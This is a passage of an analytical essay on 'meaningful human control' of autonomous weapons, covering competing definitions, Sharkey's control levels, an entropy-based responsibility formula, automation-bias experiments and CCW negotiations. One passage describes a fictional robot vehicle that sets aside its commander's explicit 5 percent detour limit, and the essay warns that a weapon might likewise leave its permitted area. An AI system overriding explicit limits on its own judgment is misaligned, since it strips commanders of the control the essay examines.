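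The two sides could agree on every fact about Phalanx and still disagree. Schwarz asks whether a person can make a morally meaningful decision in the time available, whereas Horowitz and Scharre ask whether the person can make an informed and lawful one. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the purpose of control, which the phrase "meaningful human control" leaves undefined. Some vagueness would remain even if states agreed on the purpose. A tenth of a second is too short for anyone to veto an attack and ten minutes is usually enough, but no definition sets the boundary between them. States could set a minimum number of seconds, or measure how often operators stop a mistaken attack.

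A commander might set the area, the time window and the type of target, then launch a weapon that cannot be recalled. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control would say that control is missing, since it demanded a means of rapidly suspending or aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that a trained operator who understands how a weapon will behave has effective control even if it cannot be recalled. Russia is closer to the campaigners on this point, because it also wants weapons to have an override.

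States could settle that question by definition too. They could side with Horowitz and Scharre and require only that the commander have good reason to believe the situation in the area will not change before the weapon strikes. Two states could still disagree about whether a six-hour flight meets that test, even if they accept the same estimate of the danger, perhaps one chance in fifty that a civilian vessel enters the area and matches the target profile. Horowitz and Scharre observe that a military's tolerance for risk can vary considerably with its culture and strategic position. An army that fears defeat within the week may accept odds that a neutral neighbour, whose fishermen work nearby, would refuse.

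In this case the definition, the facts and the context are all the same, but the verdict still depends on who is judging. Of the hard cases, this one gives Russia's charge the most support. The army may sincerely believe that the risk is reasonable, but that belief is also convenient, and an outsider can hardly tell whether the army would hold it if the fishermen were from its own country.

### Command in place of control

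Some military researchers would drop the word "control" for weapons that nobody can supervise continuously. Devitt introduced "meaningful human command" and modelled it on advance care directives, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Before a mission, when they have time to think carefully, commanders would work through the system's possible decisions in simulation. The simulation would slow down a fast system, or speed up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean, so that a person could follow it. Commanders would then authorise the system's actions in an "advance control directive".

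*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, based on mission command, the practice in many Western militaries of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The machine acts on its own within the commander's intent, meaning the purpose, method and desired end state of the operation. The paper argues that control assumes constant supervision, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming and which reduces the speed that makes autonomy useful.

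They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route, prioritises concealment over speed, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no connection, and it takes the detour anyway. Partway through the detour, the message reaches the commander, who approves the decision.

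Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. Their proposal also defines some of what "control" leaves open, by naming the commander as the responsible human and the mission as the thing to be directed. But it makes the vagueness worse, because the vehicle set aside the order's one exact limit to serve the broader intent of saving the soldier, staying hidden and avoiding delay. A weapon that did the same might leave its permitted search area because the mission seemed to require it.

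The commander, who had the most reason to approve, then decided whether the vehicle had stayed within the commander's intent. Changing the term for human control therefore does not make the assessment less dependent on who makes it. According to ESIL, the African Group in Geneva told the other delegations that the name for human control did not matter, only its substance and standards, and the vehicle's detour illustrates why.

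### When full control does not make an attack lawful

According to the Lieber Institute analysis, Russian operators have steered fibre-optic drones at civilians in Ukraine. Such attacks are crimes, but they raise none of these doubts about control. States X, Y and Z would all agree that the operator has control. So would Horowitz and Scharre, because all three components they consider essential are present: the operator makes a conscious, informed decision, has enough information to know whether the attack is lawful, and uses a weapon that does what a trained person wants.

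These drones fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person picks every target, but they are useful here for testing the concept of meaningful human control at its upper limit. If an attack can be unlawful even with the fullest control available, then how much control a person had and whether the attack was lawful are separate questions. An attack can also be lawful with less control, as when a Phalanx destroys an incoming missile over empty water without anyone approving the shot.

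The Lieber Institute analysis concludes that Russia's systems are more likely to erode compliance with the law, particularly without "meaningful human control standards". The fibre-optic drones are poor evidence for the claim about standards. Control is still useful, because it gives a person the opportunity to obey the law and makes it clear whom to prosecute if that person does not, as when a drone operator hunts a civilian.

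Separating the two questions also removes one source of bias. An assessor appalled by what a weapon did, or hostile to the state that used it, may be tempted to find that control was lacking. The fibre-optic drones show that this finding can be false even when the outrage is justified. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is open to this confusion. The drone responds perfectly to its operator's murderous reasons. If only good reasons count as "relevant moral reasons", the drone fails the test, and "control" comes to mean acting rightly. Every disagreement about the morality of a war would then also be a disagreement about control.

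### Crootof's floor

Crootof accepts that meaningful human control is imprecise but thinks a treaty could still use it. A well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is clearly in control. Someone like the button-presser with the light bulb is "merely a human rubber stamp". There is a wide grey area between the two, which includes cyber defence, where attacks come so fast that waiting for a human to approve each response would be dangerous. But disagreement about the grey area doesn't make the clear cases doubtful, so states could forbid rubber-stamping before they settle what to do about cyber defence.

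The "floor" in Crootof's title is the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, not a minimum amount of control. She does not want any reading of meaningful human control to weaken these duties, and she criticises the strict standard of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. If every attack required full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting, a commander might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition, at greater risk to both civilians and the crew. Crootof would reject any definition that increased control by adding to these risks, so her floor limits how much control a treaty may demand.

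The minimum has to come from the rubber-stamp case, and it is firm only if everyone agrees that a rubber stamp is not meaningful human control. State Z disagrees because it thinks the programming has already supplied the control and the person at the button is not needed. An American delegate implied something similar at the 2014 meeting, according to an observer cited by Crootof. Russia came close to this view in 2018 when it wrote that humans set a machine's targeting functions through algorithms. A vague term can have a firm minimum, as Crootof's clear cases suggest, but states would first have to agree that programming alone is not enough.

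## Whether the degree of control can be measured

Russia doubted in 2018 that anyone could develop criteria for how much human control is enough, and so far states have not agreed on any. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of the research, found no consensus on how to put meaningful human control into practice. But researchers have proposed several ways to grade or measure control, and at least one is a formula that gives the same result to anyone who uses the same data.

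### Scales of control

The simplest scale adds two steps to the test of whether a person is in the loop. A person is on the loop if the weapon fires unless they stop it, and out of the loop if it fires without anyone supervising it. Inspectors who know how a weapon works will usually agree which of the three applies. But the scale leaves out what the person knows, which is the same weakness the light-bulb example showed. The United States delegation made this point in Geneva when it said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

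Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, offered delegates a finer scale. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

1. A person thinks about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program offers a list of targets, and a person picks from it.
3. The program picks one target, and a person has to approve it.
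4. The program picks a target and will attack unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.
5. The program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and levels 3 to 5 unacceptable. Sharkey objects to level 3 because people tend to trust a computer's answer uncritically, a problem called automation bias that Schwarz also warned about. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people working at level 3 became significantly less accurate.

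Sharkey says level 2 could be acceptable if the operator has enough time and attention to deliberate. The scale doesn't specify how much is enough, and this can matter more than the level. An operator at level 2 who has one minute to choose from a ranked list of forty targets will probably take the top one, as Sharkey warns. An operator at level 3 who studies a single target for an hour, with live video, may understand the attack far better. The five levels describe how person and machine divide the work, and the amount of control can vary a good deal within each.

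A single level also cannot describe a weapon when some of its functions are more autonomous than others. Firlej and Taeihagh compare precision-guided munitions with the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun. The munitions move and trigger by themselves but do not choose their targets, while the sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself, so neither is simply more autonomous than the other.

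Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that no single level of control suits every use. They propose "if-then" rules, under which the level the law requires would depend on the weapon's mission, where it is used, and how it performs its task. The levels would come from a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. Such rules would account for context, since they could require a higher level in a city than on the open sea. States would still have to decide which level goes with which conditions.

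### A formula for the human share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to replace levels with a number. The model in Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measures how much of an outcome comes from the person and not from the machine. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

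H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not. Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's decision to engage or hold. The operator has the last word, so X also settles what the weapon does. The human share of causal responsibility is then

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The numerator, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the operator's decision that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. The human share is zero if no uncertainty remains, because the classification predicts every decision, and 100 percent if all of it remains, because the classification doesn't help predict the decisions at all.

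Suppose a machine recommends "engage" and "hold" equally often, and the operator departs from its advice in 5 percent of cases, as often in one direction as in the other. The operator then also engages half the time, so H(X) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29 bits

and the human share is about 29 percent. If the operator departs from the advice in only 1 percent of cases, the share falls to about 8 percent. At 11 percent it reaches one half. The share is well above the rate of departure because even rare departures make the operator noticeably harder to predict. A score of 29 percent therefore doesn't mean that the operator decided 29 cases out of a hundred.

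Douer and Meyer also calculated the share an ideally rational operator would take. It rises with the operator's own ability to tell targets from other objects and falls as the machine gets better at it. In their numerical example, the human share drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person, even though the person still makes every final decision. The share can be the same whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. The person can overrule the machine in both arrangements, so information flows the same way, and the model ignores human reaction time.

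The calculation for the ideal operator assumes that the person knows how reliable the machine is, draws on separate information, and weighs mistakes the same way as the machine's designers. The last assumption strongly affects the result. With a machine three times as good as the person, the human share rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when the two had very different thresholds for engaging, because a rational operator relies less on a machine with different priorities.

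The formula itself needs less, but the behaviour of person and machine must still stay stable long enough to estimate the probabilities. That condition is hard to meet in a war, because operators learn and enemies change their tactics. Telling a departure rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent would also take hundreds of recorded decisions, and many weapons will never produce that many.

The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how much control somebody had over one particular strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added three measures for assessing past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

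### The operator who flips a coin

An operator who ignored the machine and flipped a coin would score 100 percent, because knowing the machine's advice would not help predict the decision, and H(X|Y) would equal H(X). The calculations for ideal operators exclude this case, because a rational person who could not recognise a target would follow the machine. But nothing excludes it when researchers apply the formula to people's actual decisions.

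An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine advises would score zero on this measure, because the advice predicts every decision perfectly. An operator who examines every recommendation from a machine that makes no mistakes, and approves them all for good reasons, would also score zero, the same as one who approves everything without reading it.

The score measures how independent the person's decisions are of the machine, not how good they are. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Departures like this one raise the human share even when the machine is right.

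Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires *some* causal responsibility. This would make a score above zero necessary, though they do not claim that a high score is sufficient. Even the necessary condition is doubtful, because the conscientious operator made no difference to the outcome while the machine was working well but would have stopped a mistake. People want human control mainly for when the machine is wrong.

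Two simpler figures, taken together, avoid the problem. In a training exercise, the organisers can mix wrong recommendations with right ones and measure the share of each that the operator stops. An operator who flips a coin stops half of each, one who approves everything stops none, and one who rejects everything stops all. The difference between the two shares is zero in all three cases. It is large for a competent operator, who stops most of the wrong recommendations and few of the right ones. This method only works where somebody knows the right answers, which is often not the case in combat.

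### Measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments that compared people's subjective sense of how much they contributed with the formula's results. Students played quality inspectors in a factory and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them how a machine had classified the item. The experimenters controlled how easily the students could tell the rectangles apart and how accurate the light was. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two machines, and afterwards rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

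Sixty students took part in the first experiment and thirty in the second. The predicted share in the table is that of an ideally rational inspector.

| Student's own accuracy | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
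| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, but set to give many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six groups, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between measured and felt responsibility. On average, people's impressions of their own contribution closely followed their actual contribution. But these correlations are based on only six group averages, which hide the differences between individuals. The students' scores for felt responsibility also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed.

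The largest gap between prediction and behaviour appeared when students with low accuracy worked with the accurate machine. They should have followed it nearly all the time, which would have made the human share 12 percent, but they overrated their own ability and the share was 46 percent. They would have done better by relying only on the light. A rule requiring a higher human share would have made them rely on it even less and probably make more mistakes.

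### Cadets and bad advice

Automation bias is easier to measure than control as a whole, because an experimenter can give people wrong advice and count how often they take it. Kahn and colleagues did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022 and were similar in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

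The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Among trials with wrong advice only, and after adjustment for differences such as age and background in AI, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets' rate is roughly half the public's by either measure, but a treaty that set a maximum for automation bias would have to specify which measure it used.

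The groups hardly differed in the opposite error, failing to follow correct advice. Cadets did this in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may just have been confident in their first answer.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions. If control means relying on a machine as much as it deserves, the difference between the two conditions comes closer to measuring control than the total number of departures does.

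Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not randomly assign people to attend West Point. The cadets were also better at the task in the practice rounds, with 77 percent correct answers against 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers took practice scores into account. However, the experiment was a short online test with bonus points for taking part, and those conditions are very different from a night shift in a targeting cell.

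People can be easy to sway even when the stakes seem higher. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, with advice from a robot. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random and so carried no information about who was a combatant. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

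These experiments show that researchers don't have to agree on what "meaningful" means before they can measure how people respond to a machine's advice, but they don't show how many errors are too many.

### Whether experts agree on what is enough

UNIDIR came closest to testing whether informed people would choose the same degree of control. Between September 2020 and June 2021, it held six table-top exercises for 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries, including Russia. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes four scenarios in a land war that varied in the type of target and the risk to civilians. For each step of an attack, from finding the target to assessing the damage, the experts chose among full direct control and a human in, on or off the loop.

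The report concludes that "consensus did not emerge", but few experts chose either full direct control or full autonomy throughout, and most wanted something in between. For the final checks on a target when civilians were at high risk, the legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while the technical and military experts would also accept a human in the loop. Views on firing the weapon were most divided when the target's location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, which looks like the easiest case. The experts were spread almost evenly across all four options in that case.

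The exercise overstates the disagreement, so it supports Russia less than it appears to. UNIDIR asked for the "most suitable" level of control, and each profession interpreted this differently. Technical experts considered what was feasible, military experts what was useful, and legal experts what was lawful. A lawyer and an officer who gave different answers may therefore not have disagreed. The even spread of answers in the low-risk case may also mean that several levels were good enough, since the experts had to name the most suitable level rather than the lowest acceptable one.

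The results also do not show how often assessors agreed. UNIDIR collected the scores to start discussions, not for statistical analysis. The experts found that the right level for one step depends on the levels chosen for the steps before and after it, so their answers on a single step are hard to compare. A proper test would give the same detailed cases to assessors from rival states, ask each whether the control was sufficient for one stated purpose, and count how often they agreed.

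### Measures and limits

A recent attempt to turn meaningful human control into a single score shows that such a score depends on choices as well as measurement. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) grades cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five weighted criteria: how well the state understands the weapon (25 percent), can predict it (25 percent) and can override it (30 percent), how much time it has to intervene (10 percent), and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards (10 percent). Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010, scores 0.44, and an imaginary well-governed system scores 0.91.

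The pass mark depends on how likely the target is to be civilian and on a minimum ratio of military advantage to harm, which the paper sets at 15. It is 0.875 if the target is 85 percent likely to be civilian, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and the pass mark normative, and note that no court has adopted a ratio of 15.

Some of their results hardly depend on such choices. The imaginary system's lowest grade on any of the five points is 0.85, and no real operation in the study has a grade above 0.70, so the imaginary system scores higher under any weights. Whether it passes is much less certain. At the lower pass mark, it would fail if an assessor marked it down by slightly more than 0.035 on every point. A weapon can also pass despite a serious weakness. With perfect grades on everything else, it would pass with only 0.60 for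 override, although the pass mark is based on a grade of 0.93 for that point.

Speed limits work in a similar way. Two police officers with a working radar gun will agree that a car was doing 45 kilometres an hour, whatever they think of the driver, but they can't use the radar gun to determine whether the limit should be 30 or 50. A council decides that by weighing the risk to pedestrians against travel time, and another council may decide differently. The limit is a political choice, but once it is set, whether a driver broke it is a question of fact.

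Roff and Moyes left open whether there is a "fundamental threshold" of necessary human control. Nothing in these studies suggests that there is one waiting for researchers to discover, and to that extent Russia is right. It does not follow that findings about control must be "purely subjective", as a Russian delegate put it in 2019. States could choose a threshold, as councils do, and assessors with access to the same test results could then apply it in the same way. (Whether a state would share those results with its rivals is a separate problem.)

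The comparison makes the case for a treaty look stronger than it is in one respect. Nearly everyone agrees that speed is the right thing to measure on a road, because faster cars take longer to stop and hit harder, but there is no such agreement about what to measure for control. The human share, the time available for a veto and the rate of automation bias can rank the same two weapons in opposite orders, and the choice among them depends on what the control is for. States would have to agree on that purpose before they could argue about numbers.

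It would be hard for states to agree on the required score. Suppose they tested operators with deliberately wrong recommendations and required them to stop nine out of ten. With the same training and equipment, operators cautious enough to reach that figure will also stop more attacks that should have gone ahead. A state whose army fears defeat within the week would want a lower figure than its neutral neighbour. But the two governments would argue about the figure while negotiating the treaty, rather than about each strike after it had happened.

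## Whether a vague standard can be law

Even if states agreed on a threshold, Russia would still object that meaningful human control has "no general relation to law". This could mean that existing law does not require human control, which several supporters of the concept accept. It could also mean that human control can never become a legal requirement. That claim is much harder to defend, because the law of war already relies on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which leave much to judgement.

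### What existing law requires

Governments argued about this most fully in an online meeting on 28 May 2025, when the Chair of the expert group asked for views on the compromise wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Varella, the wording's supporters included Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC, though Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

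The American delegation disputed the suggestion in the Chair's background paper that the concept was well settled. It said that the term was new and that neither treaties nor customary law contained such a requirement. It argued that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would give states even more room for different readings. It therefore preferred detailed existing rules and specific measures to what it called a "subjective approach".

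Britain and Australia supported the wording even though they saw human control as a means of complying with the law and not as a separate duty. Britain explained that people must be able to make informed judgements about using a weapon and to control its effects. On this view, human control helps people obey the law of war roughly as working brakes help drivers obey the duty not to run people over. A driver with bad brakes who hits nobody has not broken that duty, but most countries still require working brakes, so one law can require the means of obeying another.

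Austria thought the concept was closer to existing law. It cited Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I and Rule 19, "Control during the Execution of Attacks", of the ICRC's study of customary law. Both deal with calling off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States denied that this came close to a rule on human control, and the wording favours its position. A crew cannot call back a shell it has fired at a barracks, but that alone does not make the shot unlawful. The duty to call off an attack still supports Moyes's view that the law presupposes some human control, though it does not specify how much.

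The meeting also produced some evidence for the American complaint about the "package". South Africa took control to mean operating the weapon directly, and judgement to mean the higher decision to use it. Australia counted design, testing and the setting of parameters as control, which meant that much of the control could be over before anyone deployed the weapon. Germany thought control already included some judgement. All three wanted human control of some kind, but their definitions would give the duty to different people.

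South Korea agreed that new rules were needed but wanted them clearly defined, so it asked for a written explanation of the term. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice. Mexico preferred to negotiate specific new rules instead of a common understanding of the old ones. These proposals all depend on states being able to give the term content it doesn't yet have. The Chair's draft moved in that direction too. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that by January 2026 the Chair had moved the wording on human control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

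### Whether "appropriate" is any clearer

The United States has had its own standard since 2012, when a Pentagon directive began requiring designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and said the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Supporters of "meaningful" could say the same about their word, and Article 36 had offered "appropriate" as a substitute for it.

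By 2018, delegations had used so many variants of "meaningful human control" that the Chair of the expert group arranged them in columns. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, reproduces the columns, whose four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns yield 192 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving sufficient human supervision". Kakko argues that the competing terms mean essentially the same thing. This is right about the qualifiers, but the nouns differ. Someone who fires whenever a light bulb comes on controls the trigger without exercising judgement. A planner who studies a target for a week and then launches a missile that nobody can recall exercises judgement, but has no control over the missile after launch. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoids "control" because the word may suggest a tool that depends on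 constant human input.

Firlej and Taeihagh trace how American officials turned the open term "appropriate" into more detailed requirements, such as verifying hardware and software, testing under realistic conditions, and training. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operator intended, it must either stop or seek further human input. An open term can therefore acquire definite content within a few years. But nobody can order the 128 parties to the CCW to read a term in one way, as the Pentagon can order its own staff.

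The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith is a state of mind, so this standard is more subjective in the ordinary sense than the one it was meant to replace. The United States could answer that its terms have a legal history, since states must perform their treaties in good faith and Article 57 obliges attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Lawyers can use that history to interpret the terms, but it does not specify how long a commander must look at a target.

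The United States also makes two complaints that seem opposite. In May 2025 it found the compromise wording too open to interpretation, whereas the Lieber Institute describes the country as opposing a "fixed" threshold that would handicap its forces against less scrupulous enemies. A government can consistently make both complaints if it fears that others will choose the strictest reading of an open term. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel expressed this fear in September 2026, when it said that presenting "human judgment and control" as one concept strongly invited people to think of continuous supervision. The United States does not have this worry about "appropriate" in its own directive, because it decides what the word means.

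The Lieber Institute analysis uses the war in Gaza to show how a flexible standard can weaken in practice. Israel's Lavender system proposed tens of thousands of people as targets. Overwhelmed operators often spent about twenty seconds on each and did little more than approve the system's recommendation. Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones, so the case does not show how the Pentagon would behave. But an army under pressure could call twenty seconds an appropriate level of judgement, and the word "appropriate" would not rule that out.

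The American request for specific measures is a better answer to vagueness than another adjective, but American conduct in 2026 casts some doubt on the request. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) notes that the press report on the safeguards deleted in September relied on anonymous sources and placed the deletions in the last 15 hours of the talks. "Predictable" and "reliable" are also words of degree, so a government that wants precise rules could consistently reject them. A preference for precise rules is a weaker explanation for why the diplomats also removed human review of targets selected by AI, which was one of the more specific measures in the draft.

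### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained that legislators give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court gives a standard much of its content afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to work it out. A rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, while a standard is better for situations that are rare or that differ a great deal. If courts follow their earlier decisions, a standard gradually turns into a set of rules.

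Kaplow's test gives mixed results for human control. Armies may launch the same munition thousands of times, which favours a rule. But the degree of control needed differs between the open sea and a crowded city, and between a ship's gun and a loitering munition, which favours a standard.

His account also implies a practical problem for a standard negotiated in Geneva, because someone has to decide what it requires and the CCW has no court of its own. National courts and international tribunals might rule on a few cases, usually years after the attack. Until then, each state would interpret the standard for itself, which is what the United States fears.

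The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that legislators could not avoid leaving some of a rule's content open. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but people may doubt whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided in advance how much they value quiet in the park against children's enjoyment of toy cars. When such a case arises, an official has to make a choice that the words do not determine. Hart accepted this, but he did not conclude that the rule was no law or that it left the ordinary car in doubt.

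Timothy Endicott went further in *Vagueness in Law* (2000), arguing that vagueness is unavoidable in law and that some cases have no single right answer, but that this does not defeat the rule of law. The rule of law is opposed to arbitrary government, and a precise rule can be arbitrary too. For example, a treaty that required every operator to have at least sixty seconds to veto an attack would forbid a ship's crew from stopping a missile that arrives in twenty seconds, but would let an army search a crowded street with a weapon that gave its operator sixty-one seconds.

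In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), Jeremy Waldron discussed a law that requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. A driver with a numerical limit can check the speedometer, but a vague law still guides drivers by requiring them to think about the road, the weather and the traffic. This suits human control unusually well, since its supporters want a person to think about the attack instead of working through a procedure. But this kind of guidance depends on the driver wanting to drive reasonably, so a vague standard offers little protection against a government that is looking for an excuse.

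### Vague terms in the law of war

The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, but Additional Protocol I gives no formula for weighing the military value of destroying a bridge against the lives of the people who live next to it. In 2000, a committee set up by the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered this problem when it reviewed NATO's bombing campaign. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian harm and military advantage differently, and that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases.

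Russia makes nearly the same complaint about human control, yet it accepts the proportionality rule. The committee proposed to judge proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would decide, rather than conclude that it was outside the law, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases. In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. This test still requires judgement, but an attacker can no longer defend an attack simply by saying that it seemed proportionate at the time.

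Those who plan an attack must also take all "feasible" precautions. The CCW's 1980 protocols on mines and incendiary weapons define these as precautions that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. These terms are flexible too. In 1996 the parties revised the protocol on mines and added a list of circumstances, including the long-term effect of the mines on local civilians, the use of fences and warnings, and the availability of alternatives. The list came sixteen years after the original definition, and it still doesn't say how much weight each circumstance has.

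States banned small exploding bullets in 1868 because the bullets would uselessly aggravate the suffering of wounded men, and in 1899 they agreed at The Hague to a general ban on weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering". The International Court of Justice defined such suffering in 1996 as harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives. In 1997 the ICRC tried to make the standard measurable by proposing medical criteria, including death rates above 25 percent on the battlefield or 5 percent in hospital. It withdrew the criteria in 2001 after governments objected. The general standard remained law, and states banned particular weapons separately, as in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

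### What a new term lacks

Critics can reply that these terms gained meaning as armies wrote manuals, tribunals decided cases and governments argued in public about particular attacks. A lawyer advising a commander on what "excessive" means can draw on decades of such material, but would have mainly conference papers to consult on "meaningful human control". The wording that states adopted in Additional Protocol I in 1977 was also partly a record of what some armies already told their soldiers. The American army's 1956 field manual, for example, forbade loss of life and damage out of proportion to the military advantage.

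That is a serious difference, though critics can exaggerate how much content the old terms have gained. Manuals and courts mainly settled how to judge, telling the assessor to consider the information available at the time and what a reasonable commander would have made of it. They settled much less about how much harm is too much. Judges once tried to set a number on a related question. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal relied on a distance of 200 metres from a military target to decide whether Croatian shelling had been indiscriminate, but the appeals judges rejected that figure the following year because the trial judges had not explained where it came from.

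States could borrow the settled part of this law for a new treaty. They could judge whether control was sufficient by the standard of a reasonable commander, considering only what the actual commander knew or should have known. An honest mistake would then be lawful unless it resulted from a careless assumption.

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, borrows from existing law, which holds commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, of their forces' crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. Miller would define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet this responsibility. The weapon's design must let commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

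Miller tests the definition on an imaginary weapon that attacks tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for targets slightly more often than a person would. The commander could restrict it to a stretch of road far from any town, choose hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks. Near a town, a person might have to supervise it. If the enemy could jam the communications link, the commander would have to set the weapon to stop attacking whenever it lost contact. Although "necessary and reasonable" is still vague, and most of the law on command responsibility deals with crimes by soldiers rather than machine errors, military lawyers would at least be starting from familiar questions.

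"Meaningful" also differs from the old terms in a way that time alone would not remove, because it doesn't specify what the control has to be sufficient for. "Excessive" specifies which things a commander must weigh against each other, even though the weighing is hard, and "unnecessary suffering" relates the suffering to a military purpose. The elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 do specify what control is for, because they tie control and human judgement to compliance with the law of war. Control is then sufficient if it allows people to distinguish targets from civilians, weigh the harm and take precautions.

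Focusing on legal compliance makes the standard clearer but narrower. Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned in August that this focus risked playing down the broader importance of human control. The narrower standard would permit a weapon that selected enemy soldiers by itself, as long as it broke no existing rules. People who want human control for the sake of human dignity would object to that.

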